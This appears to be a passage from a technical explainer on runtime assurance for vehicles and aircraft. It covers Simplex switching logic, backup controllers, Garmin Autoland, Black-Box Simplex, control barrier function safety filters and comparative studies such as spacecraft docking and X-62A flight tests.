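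Engineers first find a small set $S$ that is certainly safe for good under the backup. For a ground vehicle $S$ can be the states in which it is parked somewhere safe, and for an airplane it can be a safe circle in the air. A state $x$ then counts as recoverable if the backup's path $x_b(t)$ from there satisfies

$$x_b(t) \in C \ \text{for}\ 0 \le t \le H, \quad \text{and} \quad x_b(H) \in S.$$

Following the path for a limited time $H$ is enough, because once the machine is in $S$ it stays safe. The logic does this in each cycle:

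1. Predict the set of states that the machine could be in at the next decision under the primary's command.
2. Follow that set forward with the backup in control.
3. Let the command through if no state along the way breaks a rule and the whole set ends up inside $S$.

The backup's recovery is usually only predicted. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) note that the machine may never have to carry it out, since the prediction is used to certify that recovery is possible.

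According to Hobbs and colleagues, simulating one recovery remains manageable for complex machines, and when an obstacle appears, the logic only has to update the simulation. But the answer depends on an accurate forecast, and noise and model errors distort the forecast more as the recovery gets longer. A larger $S$ shortens the forecast but takes more work to find in advance. A single simulation also checks only one possible path, and only at separate instants, so a proof that allows for disturbances needs reachable sets.

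Bak and colleagues combined this approach with the ellipsoid. Their $S$ is the ellipsoid from the linear matrix inequalities, but the machine may leave the ellipsoid as long as the online computation shows that the backup can bring it back without breaking a rule. The machine can therefore use many of the states that the ellipsoid's shape excludes.

To run fast enough, the algorithm encloses the possible states in a box. The engineer supplies a function that bounds how fast each state variable can change anywhere in a given box. The algorithm uses these bounds to push each face of the box outward over a short time step, then repeats from the larger box. When it reaches the end of the forecast, it starts again with half the time step, which gives a tighter answer, and it continues until its computing time runs out. The boxes become loose over long forecasts, but here the forecast only has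 to cover the machine's return to the ellipsoid.

Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) tested the method on an inverted pendulum with four state variables and a motor of limited strength. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* reports that the usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier, ellipsoid-based approach. Their slides give 247% as the largest possible improvement, based on simulations. A longer article describes the region as "over twice as large", which leaves some doubt about whether 227% is the increase or the ratio of the new size to the old. Either way, the method found more than 90% of the region that was recoverable in simulation. This is strong evidence that the ellipsoid-based approach misses much of the recoverable region, though it comes from a single system with only four variables.

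That article, also called *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), describes tests on ARM processors and on Atmel AVR microcontrollers, small chips of the kind used in appliances. The team calls these tests the first demonstration of real-time reachability computation for hybrid systems on embedded hardware.

Running on such a chip does not guarantee an answer before every deadline. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* addresses this with a version whose worst-case running time engineers can calculate beforehand. On an Infineon XMC4500 microcontroller, the smallest such bound was about 33 milliseconds, which would fit into the car's 100-millisecond cycle but not into the 5-millisecond cycle of a faster controller. For linear machines, *Anytime Ellipsoidal Over-approximation of Forward Reach Sets of Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) similarly trades precision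 for speed. Its ellipsoids get tighter when the processor has more time, and they still contain every reachable state when it has less.

### Returning control to the primary controller

Once the backup has moved the machine away from danger, the primary can usually resume its task. The same switching rule determines when this is safe, because the induction proof holds regardless of which controller was in charge before a decision. The logic may therefore return control to the primary at any decision where the check succeeds.

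Applied literally, though, this can make the machine switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call *chatter*. Suppose a car must stay at or below 25 meters per second. The primary keeps accelerating at 3 meters per second squared, the backup brakes at 5, and the logic decides every 0.1 seconds. When the car gets within 0.3 meters per second of the limit, the backup brakes for one cycle, slowing it by 0.5 meters per second. The check then succeeds, the primary accelerates again, and the car is back near the limit within a few tenths of a second. As this repeats, the car brakes hard nearly four times a second. It never exceeds the limit, but Hobbs and colleagues note that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make passengers uncomfortable.

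The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. If the car's backup keeps braking until the speed falls to 23, the car brakes about once a second. More generally, let $h(x)$ be a function that is zero on the edge of the recoverable region and grows toward the inside. The backup takes over when $h$ could fall below zero before the next decision, and it returns control only once $h$ exceeds a positive margin and the check succeeds. In a design like that of Bak and colleagues, the ellipsoid could serve as the inner boundary, where $h$ equals this margin.

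Another remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, during which the backup keeps control regardless of the check's result. This directly limits the number of switches, but it doesn't account for the machine's state. With a dwell time of 2 seconds, the car would slow from 25 to 15 meters per second each time it reached the limit. The dwell time must apply only to the backup. If the primary had a guaranteed minimum time in control, the logic could not switch when the check failed, and the proof would no longer hold.

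Hobbs and colleagues call a system *latched* if the backup stays in control until a specified release condition is met, and *unlatched* if the primary resumes as soon as the machine is back in a safe set. Both kinds are equally safe under the five assumptions, so the choice depends on how the machine is used. A long latch makes sense when the primary has probably failed and would only cause another takeover. It wastes the abilities of a primary that works well but sometimes comes close to the boundary. Designers can also reduce the number of takeovers, for example by blending the two controllers' commands near the boundary or, as Maderbacher and colleagues do, by enlarging the known recoverable region during operation.

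## What makes a backup controller trustworthy?

The proof of the switching rule assumes that the backup can keep the machine within its constraint set from every state in the recoverable region. For that to be true, a backup has to meet four requirements:

1. It works from every state in which the switching logic may call it. A faulty primary can leave a car at an angle to its lane or an aircraft in a steep bank, so tests from ordinary driving or level flight are not enough.
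2. It succeeds with the force that the actuators really have. A control law may compute a deceleration of 12 meters per second squared on a wet road that allows only 5.
3. It ends in a state that stays safe, or in a pattern that does, such as an aircraft flying in circles.
4. It is simple enough to verify.

The last requirement conflicts with the others, because each ability that helps a backup rescue the machine, such as steering, also means engineers have more to prove.

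### A car that stops in its lane

Standing still is a safe final state for a car approaching a wall, but it may not be on a highway. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second (108 kilometers per hour), and another car follows 30 meters behind at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared.

Braking as hard as possible is the best backup only if no car is following. If the backup brakes at 8 meters per second squared, the front car needs 56 meters to stop, but the car behind hits it after about three seconds at a closing speed of 15 meters per second. If the backup brakes at 4 meters per second squared, the car behind never comes closer than about 16 meters. The front car then needs 113 meters to stop, so the switching logic has to act much earlier when there is an obstacle ahead.

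The danger continues after the car has stopped. Each driver approaching at 30 meters per second needs 120 meters to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until a driver is 100 meters away, that driver will hit it at about 15 meters per second.

Suppose engineers add "nobody hits the car from behind" to the constraint set and include inattentive drivers among the disturbances. A car stopped in its lane is then never safe indefinitely, so a backup that only brakes has an empty recoverable region. The engineers can restore the region by assuming that other drivers will see the car and brake in time, but the proof then depends on those drivers' behavior. Alternatively, they can have the backup steer to the shoulder, but it then needs to find a gap in traffic and know where the shoulder is, possibly just after a camera has failed.

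### Minimal-risk maneuvers on the road

Road rules deal with this problem by requiring low risk instead of certain safety. In a *minimal-risk maneuver*, a vehicle that cannot continue its task brings itself to a state of acceptably low risk.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, defines a fallback maneuver fairly precisely. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the maneuver may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the prompt, or immediately if the vehicle or the system has a severe failure. The vehicle slows down within its lane with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 meters per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over. The regulation first applied only up to 60 kilometers per hour, but an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 and permitted automated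 lane changes.

At 130 kilometers per hour, a car covers about 360 meters during the 10 seconds and another 163 meters while braking. The fallback therefore has to drive competently for half a kilometer, and emergency braking is only a small part of that. The rule also allows the car to stop in a live lane, because it may have no better option when its sensors can no longer detect the road well.

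The ISO 23793 standard classifies these maneuvers by what the vehicle can still do. Part 1, published in 2024, covers the *straight stop*, in which the vehicle brakes without steering to follow the lane, and the *in-lane stop*, in which it continues to follow the lane. A vehicle that has lost its lane detection can still make a straight stop.

The UN has since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those in vehicles with no driver on board. It relies less on fixed numbers and requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that covers how the vehicle responds when it can't continue driving. This suits a robotaxi, which has no driver to take over and may face many kinds of road, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgment.

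### Four kinds of backup

| Kind of backup | Example | What engineers must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizing control law | Hold a pendulum upright | The state always returns to a target without breaking a rule | The proven region is often small |
| Fixed maneuver | Brake to a stop | This one maneuver ends safely | It fails where another maneuver would work |
| Short library of maneuvers | Brake, swerve left or swerve right | Each maneuver ends safely from its own region | Each maneuver adds work to every check |
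| Planner that always holds a safe plan | Compute a new route to the shoulder every cycle | The plan it holds is safe at each step | Safety depends on checks made during operation |

A stabilizing law corrects the machine continuously, so it copes well with small disturbances. But the proof that it works often holds only near the target. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues suggest a backup that first steers the machine close to the target and then hands over to the stabilizing law.

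Fixed maneuvers are easier to predict, and fighter aircraft use one to avoid hitting the ground. A library extends the idea. If maneuver $i$ can recover the machine from region $R_i$, the whole library can recover it from

$$R = R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n.$$

Once the backup controller has begun a maneuver, it must finish that maneuver unless a new check shows that a different one would also work from the current state. A car that starts to swerve and then switches to braking may be too close to the obstacle to stop.

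A planner can adapt to situations that no library covers, but it may fail to find a plan when one is needed. It must always have an earlier plan to fall back on. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a trajectory planner for vehicles in which every plan has to end in a set of states where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. If the next search fails, the vehicle carries out the plan it already has.

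### Recovering by a deadline

A stabilizing law may bring the machine back eventually, but sometimes that's too slow. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design backups that return the machine to its normal operating region within a set time. They use a Lyapunov function $V$, the energy-like quantity behind the original Simplex ellipsoids, and require it to shrink by at least a fraction $\alpha$ in every cycle:

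$$V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\alpha)V(x_k), \qquad \alpha \ge 1 - \left(\frac{r_P}{r_S}\right)^{2/N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of cycles before the deadline, $r_S$ is the distance from the target to the farthest point of the safe region, and $r_P$ is the distance to the nearest edge of the normal region. If $r_P$ is 30% of $r_S$ and the backup runs every 20 milliseconds, $V$ must fall by 1.9% per cycle to meet a deadline of 2.5 seconds, or by 4.7% per cycle to meet a deadline of 1 second.

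Requiring a backup to recover faster can shrink the region from which it can recover safely. In simulations of an inverted pendulum, Adhikary and Dey found usable backups for recovery deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds, but with a deadline of 1 second this region was too small to be useful. A simulated aircraft pitch controller could meet deadlines of both 1 and 2.5 seconds.

The method has gaps that matter for a backup. It works only for linear approximations of a machine, and its design conditions limit the state but not the command, so engineers have to check the actuators' limits separately. The formula for $\alpha$ also assumes that distance from the target shrinks in proportion to the square root of $V$, which is exact only if the ellipsoid is a sphere. For an elongated ellipsoid, the derivation drops a constant factor, so the machine could still be outside its normal region at the deadline.

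### When the constraints change suddenly

Engineers usually compute a recoverable region for constraints known in advance. If a new obstacle appears inside the region, the guarantee no longer holds. Designing a new backup at run time would restore the guarantee, but usually takes too long.

*Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) keeps the same control law and moves its target. The law pulls the state toward a target $x_o$, and the state stays within an ellipsoid centered on $x_o$ that passes through the current state. Moving the target closer to the current state shrinks the ellipsoid. The method searches for the nearest permitted target whose ellipsoid fits within the new constraints.

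Suppose a cart is at position −3, moving at speed 1 toward a target at position 0, in units that make the ellipsoid a circle. The circle has a radius of about 3.2, so the cart might overshoot as far as position 3.2. If a barrier then appears at position 2, changing the target to the cart's current position, with zero speed, reduces the radius to 1, and the cart can go no farther than −2. The new command is in effect to stop here, which explains the method's name.

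The search is a small optimization problem, which Shen and Wang solve with a formula where they can and numerically otherwise. In their simulations, the search was 100 to 10,000 times faster than redesigning the controller. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, the search succeeded in 49.44% of cases, while redesigning the controller never succeeded.

That is a large improvement, but the method still failed in about half the cases. It also can't help if the machine is already breaking a new constraint when the change occurs. Its proof covers only linear models and targets where the machine can stay. A car on a highway, for example, can't use its current state as a target because it is moving.

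### Garmin Autoland

A car can stop in its lane, but an aircraft can only circle until its fuel runs out, so a lasting safe state means being on the ground. Garmin Autoland is a certified system that lands an aircraft when the pilot can't.

Autoland starts when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft. According to Garmin, the factors it uses to choose an airport and runway include weather, fuel, terrain, obstacles and the runway's length and surface. It then flies there, communicates with air traffic control and lands. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop approved for Autoland in September 2026, the system can also alert the emergency services, and it shuts down the engine after the aircraft stops.

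Autoland was first certified in May 2020, on the Piper M600. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by October 2026 it was on more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models. Nearly 250 of those were retrofits. Two of the models certified in 2026, the HondaJet Elite II and the Embraer Phenom 300EV, were the first twin-engine jets to have it.

Its record in real emergencies is much shorter. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts one recorded activation. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically because the cabin air had become too thin. Autoland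 selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport and landed the aircraft there without injuries.

Neither pilot was incapacitated, although the system's automated messages reported that they were. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the operator said the pilots had deliberately left the system in control as a "conservative judgment". King Air Magazine adds that they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

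The flight shows that the whole sequence can work in real airspace after a real failure. It doesn't show how well Autoland performs when nobody can correct it. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Trust in Autoland therefore has to come mainly from the testing and analysis behind its certification.

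Autoland also shows that a backup doesn't have to be simple if engineers have the resources to verify it. Choosing an airport and landing there is more complicated than much of what an autopilot does, but regulators have certified Autoland on many aircraft models. It is incomplete as runtime assurance, though, because it activates only in response to a button, an inactive pilot or a loss of cabin pressure. It would not take over from an alert pilot flying toward a mountain.

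### Black-Box Simplex: a backup that nobody has verified

Some of the best backup candidates are hard to verify in advance, such as neural networks and planners that solve an optimization problem every cycle. The Black-Box Simplex architecture accepts such a backup and checks each plan it produces. Mehmood and colleagues introduced the design, and Sheikhi and colleagues later extended it to groups of machines.

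The switching logic always stores a sequence of commands that it has found to be *permanently safe*. This means that the machine breaks no rule while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever, whatever the disturbances. For a car, the sequence might be to steer to the side of the road, brake, and then keep the brakes on. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. The primary controller computes a command $z$.
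2. The backup proposes a sequence $t$ that begins with $z$ and continues with a recovery.
3. The switching logic predicts where $t$ would take the machine. If $t$ is permanently safe, it replaces the stored sequence $s$. Otherwise the logic keeps $s$.
4. The logic sends the first command of the stored sequence to the actuators and deletes it from the sequence, unless it is the only one left.

If the backup proposes a bad plan, crashes or takes too long, the logic continues with the stored sequence. The logic does the same if its own check runs out of time.

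The proof is again by induction and doesn't depend on the quality of either controller. The machine starts with a permanently safe sequence, such as staying parked. Suppose the stored sequence is permanently safe at some cycle. If the logic accepts a new one, that sequence is permanently safe because it passed the check. If the logic rejects it, the old sequence is still permanently safe because the machine has only carried out part of it. Either way, the next command is safe and the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the next state.

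This proof would also hold for a logic that rejected every proposal and so never let the primary take control. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about *transparency*. It states that the primary's commands always go through if a safe continuation exists after each of them, the backup always finds one, and the logic accepts every sequence that is permanently safe. A poor backup therefore reduces performance but doesn't make the system unsafe.

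The architecture does not require a verified backup, but it still needs a correct checker, an accurate model, an initial safe sequence and a way to recognize a permanently safe ending. In a simulation of robots crossing a circle, an ending counted as permanently safe if the robots' straight-line paths would never cross again.

In one run with seven robots, the backup proposed paths that crossed, and the stored sequence kept the robots apart. In another, with 12 robots, the logic rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. Over repeated runs, however, an average of only about 8% of the robots in groups of 12 reached their targets, and none did in larger groups, because one predicted conflict made every robot return to its stored commands. Sheikhi and colleagues then changed the logic to return only some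 robots at first, adding more until the combined plan passed the check. The success rate rose to 99% with 12 robots and 59% with 16.

The other test used simulated F-16s flying toward one another across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks advise one aircraft about one intruder, so using them for larger groups was a deliberate misuse.

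| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex, limit 1,500 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but turned them much farther off their routes than necessary. With 15, the aircraft flew around one another as if on a roundabout, a pattern nobody had programmed.

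These results are strong evidence that a checker can make bad controllers safe in simulation. Real flight would be harder in two ways, the first being computing time. The F-16 simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft, and the logic made a decision every two seconds. Between decisions, one processor could therefore predict only about seven seconds of flight for each of 15 aircraft, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code or more processors would help.

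Uncertainty is harder to handle. The aircraft tests assumed an exact model. For the robots, Sheikhi and colleagues also computed reachable sets with small random disturbances, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots over 12 steps. But a stored sequence of commands is fixed and doesn't correct for wind or sensor error, so the range of possible positions grows as the prediction gets longer. If the last command repeats forever, even small disturbances can eventually push two robots together. A lasting guarantee then requires the sequence to end either with a controller that keeps correcting for disturbances, such as a stabilizing law, or with the machine at rest where disturbances can't move it.

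## Should the system switch controllers or adjust the command?

When the primary controller's command is even slightly too risky, a switch discards it. The car approaching the wall goes within one cycle from holding its speed to full braking, even if gentle braking a little earlier would have been enough. A safety filter makes that gentler correction by sending the safe command closest to the primary's.

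To do this, the filter needs a rule that separates safe commands from unsafe ones at every state. The most common rule uses a *control barrier function*.

### From a safe set to a limit on commands

Let $h(x)$ be a function of the state that is zero or positive in a safe set and negative outside it, and let $\dot{h}$ be its rate of change. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that a system stays in the set if $\dot{h} \ge 0$ everywhere on the edge, where $h = 0$, as long as $h$ is not flat there.

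A filter can't use Nagumo's condition directly, because the condition places no limit on the command until the machine is exactly on the edge. Some early designs required $\dot{h} \ge 0$ throughout the set. That is safe, but far too strict, since a car could then never use up any of its spare stopping distance. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace how researchers arrived at a condition between these two:

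$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\gamma h(x).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a positive constant, measured per second. Far from the edge $h$ is large, so it may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, then

$$h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))\,e^{-\gamma t},$$

and the right-hand side never drops below zero, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. (In the general theory, any increasing function $\alpha(h)$ with $\alpha(0) = 0$ can replace $\gamma h$.) The function $h$ is a control barrier function if at least one available command meets the condition at every state in the set.

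The filter then looks for the command nearest to the primary's that meets the condition. Suppose the machine obeys $\dot{x} = f(x) + G(x)u$. The filter solves this problem in every cycle:

$$u_{act} = \underset{u \in U}{\arg\min}\ \lVert u - u_{des} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + G(x)u\big) \ge -\gamma h(x).$$

- $u_{des}$ is the primary's command, $u_{act}$ the one that reaches the actuators, and $U$ the set of commands that the actuators can carry out.
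- $\arg\min$ means the value of $u$ that makes the expression after it as small as possible. That expression is the squared distance between $u$ and the primary's command.
- $f(x)$ is how the state would change with a command of zero, and the matrix $G(x)$ is how the command alters that change.
- $\nabla h(x)$ lists how fast $h$ changes with each state variable, so the left side of the inequality is $\dot{h}$.

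This is a *quadratic program*, meaning the quantity to minimize is quadratic in $u$ and the constraints are linear. Standard software solves small ones in about a millisecond. Each safety rule adds one constraint.

### The car with a filter

The car's state is its distance $d$ to the wall and its speed $v$, and its command is the acceleration $a$. As in the switching example, it can brake at $b = 5$ meters per second squared and accelerate at up to 3. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

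$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $a$, so $\dot{h} = -v - va/b$. Putting this into the condition and solving for $a$ gives

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

Because there is only one command, the filter needs no solver. It sends whichever is lower, the primary's acceleration or this limit. At 20 meters per second the limit works out as follows, in meters per second squared:

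| Distance to the wall | Spare distance $h$ | Limit with $\gamma = 1$ | Limit with $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 m | 3.0 (full throttle) | none |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | none |
| 46.4 m | 6.4 m | −3.4 | 3.0 (full throttle) |
| 44 m | 4 m | −4.0 | 0 |
| 42 m | 2 m | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5.0 (full braking) | −5.0 (full braking) |

The switching logic, checking every 0.1 seconds and allowing for full throttle, had to act at about 43.2 meters. The filter begins to restrict full throttle almost 29 meters earlier with $\gamma = 1$ and about 3 meters earlier with $\gamma = 5$.

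The low value gives a smoother ride in return. If the primary is only holding its speed, the filter with $\gamma = 1$ starts braking at 60 meters and takes about two seconds to build up to 4 meters per second squared. With $\gamma = 5$, it starts at 44 meters and reaches the same deceleration in a third of a second. A lower $\gamma$ therefore makes the filter intervene earlier and more gradually. A switch that has access to the primary's command waits until about 42 meters, then applies full braking at once. The filter makes the smallest change that its condition allows at each moment, but with a low $\gamma$ it may interfere for much longer than a switch would.

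All of this assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. A real filter holds each command until the next cycle, so the guarantee can fail. With $\gamma = 20$, the formula allows full throttle until the car is 41.6 meters from the wall. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 39.6 meters away and need 41.2 meters to stop. The guarantee can also fail at lower values of $\gamma$. For a car at rest 2 centimeters from the wall, the formula sets no limit, but one cycle of full throttle would make a collision unavoidable.

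The filter therefore needs a margin, or a condition on the next state. If $\Delta$ is the time between decisions, it can require

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1 - \gamma\Delta)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma\Delta \le 1.$$

When $\gamma\Delta = 1$, this condition requires only that the next state be in the safe set, which is what the switching logic checks when it has access to the command. The filter then intervenes as late as the switch does, but still adjusts the command no more than necessary.

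### Finding a barrier function

Setting $h = d$ doesn't work for the car because the rate of change of $h$ is then $-v$, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition doesn't constrain the braking. Subtracting the stopping distance from $d$ solves this, but few machines have such a formula.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) describes the shortcuts that engineers take instead. Some engineers assume that the actuators have unlimited force, or that the controller can set the speed directly, which may be adequate at low speeds but fails for fast machines. Others use special barrier functions for rules that the command affects only indirectly, such as a limit on position, but these don't guarantee that the program has a solution when force is limited.

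If the program has no solution, the filter has no safe command to send. Suppose the car's barrier function assumes braking of 5, but the road is wet and the brakes can produce only 4. As $h$ approaches zero, the condition requires harder braking than the car can produce. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for such cases, so a well-designed filter may still contain a switch.

### Explicit and implicit versions

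Switches and filters can both be *explicit*, relying on a safe set computed in advance, or *implicit*, relying on simulating the backup during operation, which makes four designs.

The explicit filter is the only one of the four designs that needs no backup controller in normal operation. The only requirement on its safe set is that some available command always keeps the machine safe. Such a set can be larger than the recoverable region of any particular backup, but a large one is hard to find.

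The implicit filter avoids that search with a *backup control barrier function*. It uses the same forecast as the online check for switches, in which the backup's path $x_b(t)$ must keep $g \ge 0$ for a time $H$ and end in the safe set $S$. If $s$ is a function that is nonnegative only in $S$, the barrier function is

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\min_{0 \le t \le H} g(x_b(t)),\ s(x_b(H))\Big\}.$$

It measures how close the recovery would come to breaking a rule or failing to reach $S$. If the car's backup is full braking, its closest approach to the wall is $d - v^2/(2b)$, the same function as before.

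In each cycle the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the backup from the current state.
2. It computes how a small change in the current state would shift each later point on that path. This takes a matrix of sensitivities, which it updates along the path.
3. It writes one barrier condition for each of a series of moments on the path, and one for the end point.
4. It solves the quadratic program with all of these constraints.

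Chen and colleagues prove that this program always has a solution while $h_I \ge 0$, because the backup's own command is a solution. If the machine follows the backup now, the rest of the predicted path does not change, so none of the values along it get worse. The end point moves, but the backup keeps it within $S$. The proof requires an accurate model and a suitable $\gamma$ for the condition at the end point.

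It also covers every moment on the path, but the software checks only some of them. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) warns that this may weaken the guarantee. Engineers can compensate by tightening the conditions at the moments the software checks.

Gacsi and colleagues apply the method to a car braking with ice under the wheels on one side. Maximum braking on every wheel would make the car spin, while equal braking on both sides would take much longer to stop it. Their filter stops the car in a short distance while keeping its rotation and sideways slip within bounds. They tested it only in simulation. Their main advance is a systematic way to construct the backup and its safe set. Earlier designers mostly relied on physical intuition and did not always check that the set was invariant.

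The backup controller limits how permissive an implicit filter can be. Chen and colleagues compared three safe sets for a car keeping to its lane, using a model with three state variables. The largest came from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, which solves a partial differential equation to approximate the biggest possible safe set. The backup method gave a smaller set, and a polynomial found by sum-of-squares programming gave the smallest. When they switched to a more aggressive backup that brakes to a stop, the backup method's set became almost identical to the Hamilton-Jacobi set.

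| Method | Computing in advance | Computing per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi | 37.3 s | 0.5 ms |
| Sum of squares | 3.6 s | 0.4 ms |
| Backup barrier function | none | 5.0 ms |

The backup method took ten times as long per cycle, but it was the only one of the three that could handle a quadrotor with 16 state variables. It needed about 33 milliseconds per cycle for the quadrotor.

### Blending and prediction

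Other filters avoid the barrier program. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mix the two controllers' commands in proportions that depend on how close the danger is:

$$u_{act} = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{des} + \lambda u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h_I(x)}.$$

The backup's share $\lambda$ is close to zero deep inside the safe set and reaches 1 at the edge. The constant $\beta$ determines how close to the edge the share rises. Since the backup has full control at the edge, the machine can't leave the safe set. The formula requires neither sensitivities nor a solver, which made it practical for an aircraft model with eight state variables.

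In each cycle, a *predictive filter* uses an optimizer to search for a sequence of commands that breaks no rule, ends with the system in a known safe set, and starts with a command as close as possible to the primary's. It can find recoveries that a fixed backup maneuver would miss, but it must solve a larger problem in the same time. If a search fails, the filter can continue with the rest of the last good sequence, much as Black-Box Simplex does.

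### Switches and filters on the same task

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested all four designs on one problem in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. A 12-kilogram spacecraft starts 9.85 kilometers from another and has to dock with it. Its thrusters push with up to 1 newton along each axis. Its speed limit is 0.2 meters per second at docking and rises by about 4 meters per second for each kilometer of distance. Its speed along any axis may also never exceed 10 meters per second. The primary controller was deliberately aggressive and ignored these limits.

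All four designs kept the simulated spacecraft within the limits:

| Design | Behavior near the limit | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | Held the spacecraft on the limit | 1.00 |
| Explicit filter | Intervened earlier and never touched the limit | 3.25 |
| Implicit switch | Chattered between the two controllers | 11.31 |
| Implicit filter | Looked the same as the explicit filter | 13.33 |

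The times are averages over 100 simulations. Simulating the backup took longer than solving the quadratic program. An explicit filter took more than three times as long as an explicit switch, but when both methods had to simulate the backup, the filter took only 18% longer than the switch.

The chatter is weaker evidence against switching than it seems, partly because neither switch had the hysteresis that engineers normally use to limit chatter. The explicit switch's backup was a simple rule that held the spacecraft exactly at the limit. The implicit switch's backup steered toward a parking orbit, so each time it took over, it pulled the spacecraft away from its task. The published results also come from a single starting state and a model without disturbances, and they don't include a comparison of fuel use or docking time.

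Hobbs and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a simpler machine, a point accelerating toward an obstacle, with ten decisions per second. The two switches behaved almost identically, and so did the two filters. The filters kept slightly farther from the obstacle because of the $\alpha$ term in their condition. In both studies, choosing between a switch and a filter mainly changed how the machine behaved, and whether the method was explicit or implicit mainly affected what engineers had to prepare and compute.

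### Jolts and lost progress

Critics object to switching because it causes discomfort and because a backup maneuver usually abandons the task. The spacecraft's backup parks the craft in an orbit instead of docking it, and a backup that turns an aircraft around at a boundary stops it from patrolling along that boundary. Singletary and colleagues argue that abandoning the task is becoming less acceptable as robots and aircraft have to work close to their limits.

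They tested their blending filter in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. The filter kept the aircraft within both limits and left the pilot partly in control. The team completed all 14 planned tests. This is a much stronger demonstration than a simulation, but the team did not fly a switching system for comparison.

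These systems also depend on the accuracy of their models. In one test of g-forces, the system capped the pilot's command at 4 g, which should have kept the aircraft from exceeding 4 g according to the simplified model. The real aircraft briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g.

### Model errors, missing solutions and certification

A switch also depends on its model, but many backups move the machine back toward the middle of the safe set, where small errors matter less. A filter may keep the machine near the edge for as long as the primary pushes toward it. If the machine leaves the set, $h$ becomes negative and the barrier condition requires $h$ to rise. This brings the machine back if a suitable command exists, but the machine may already have broken a rule.

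Engineers can require the condition to hold for every disturbance within known limits. Suppose a slope may add up to 0.5 meters per second squared to the car's acceleration. If they only subtract 0.5 from the permitted acceleration, the filter requires braking of 5.5 at the edge, and the program has no solution. They have to redesign $h$ around the guaranteed braking of 4.5, which increases the stopping distance from 40 to 44.4 meters. Newer methods reduce such losses or cover other errors. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses running estimates of unknown model parameters in the constraints, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles errors in the estimated state.

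*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) argues for switching because a filter's optimization problem can have no solution when force is limited, safety rules conflict or engineers add margins for uncertainty. If the command doesn't enter the machine's equations linearly, the problem is no longer quadratic with linear constraints, and it becomes hard to guarantee that the solver finishes on time.

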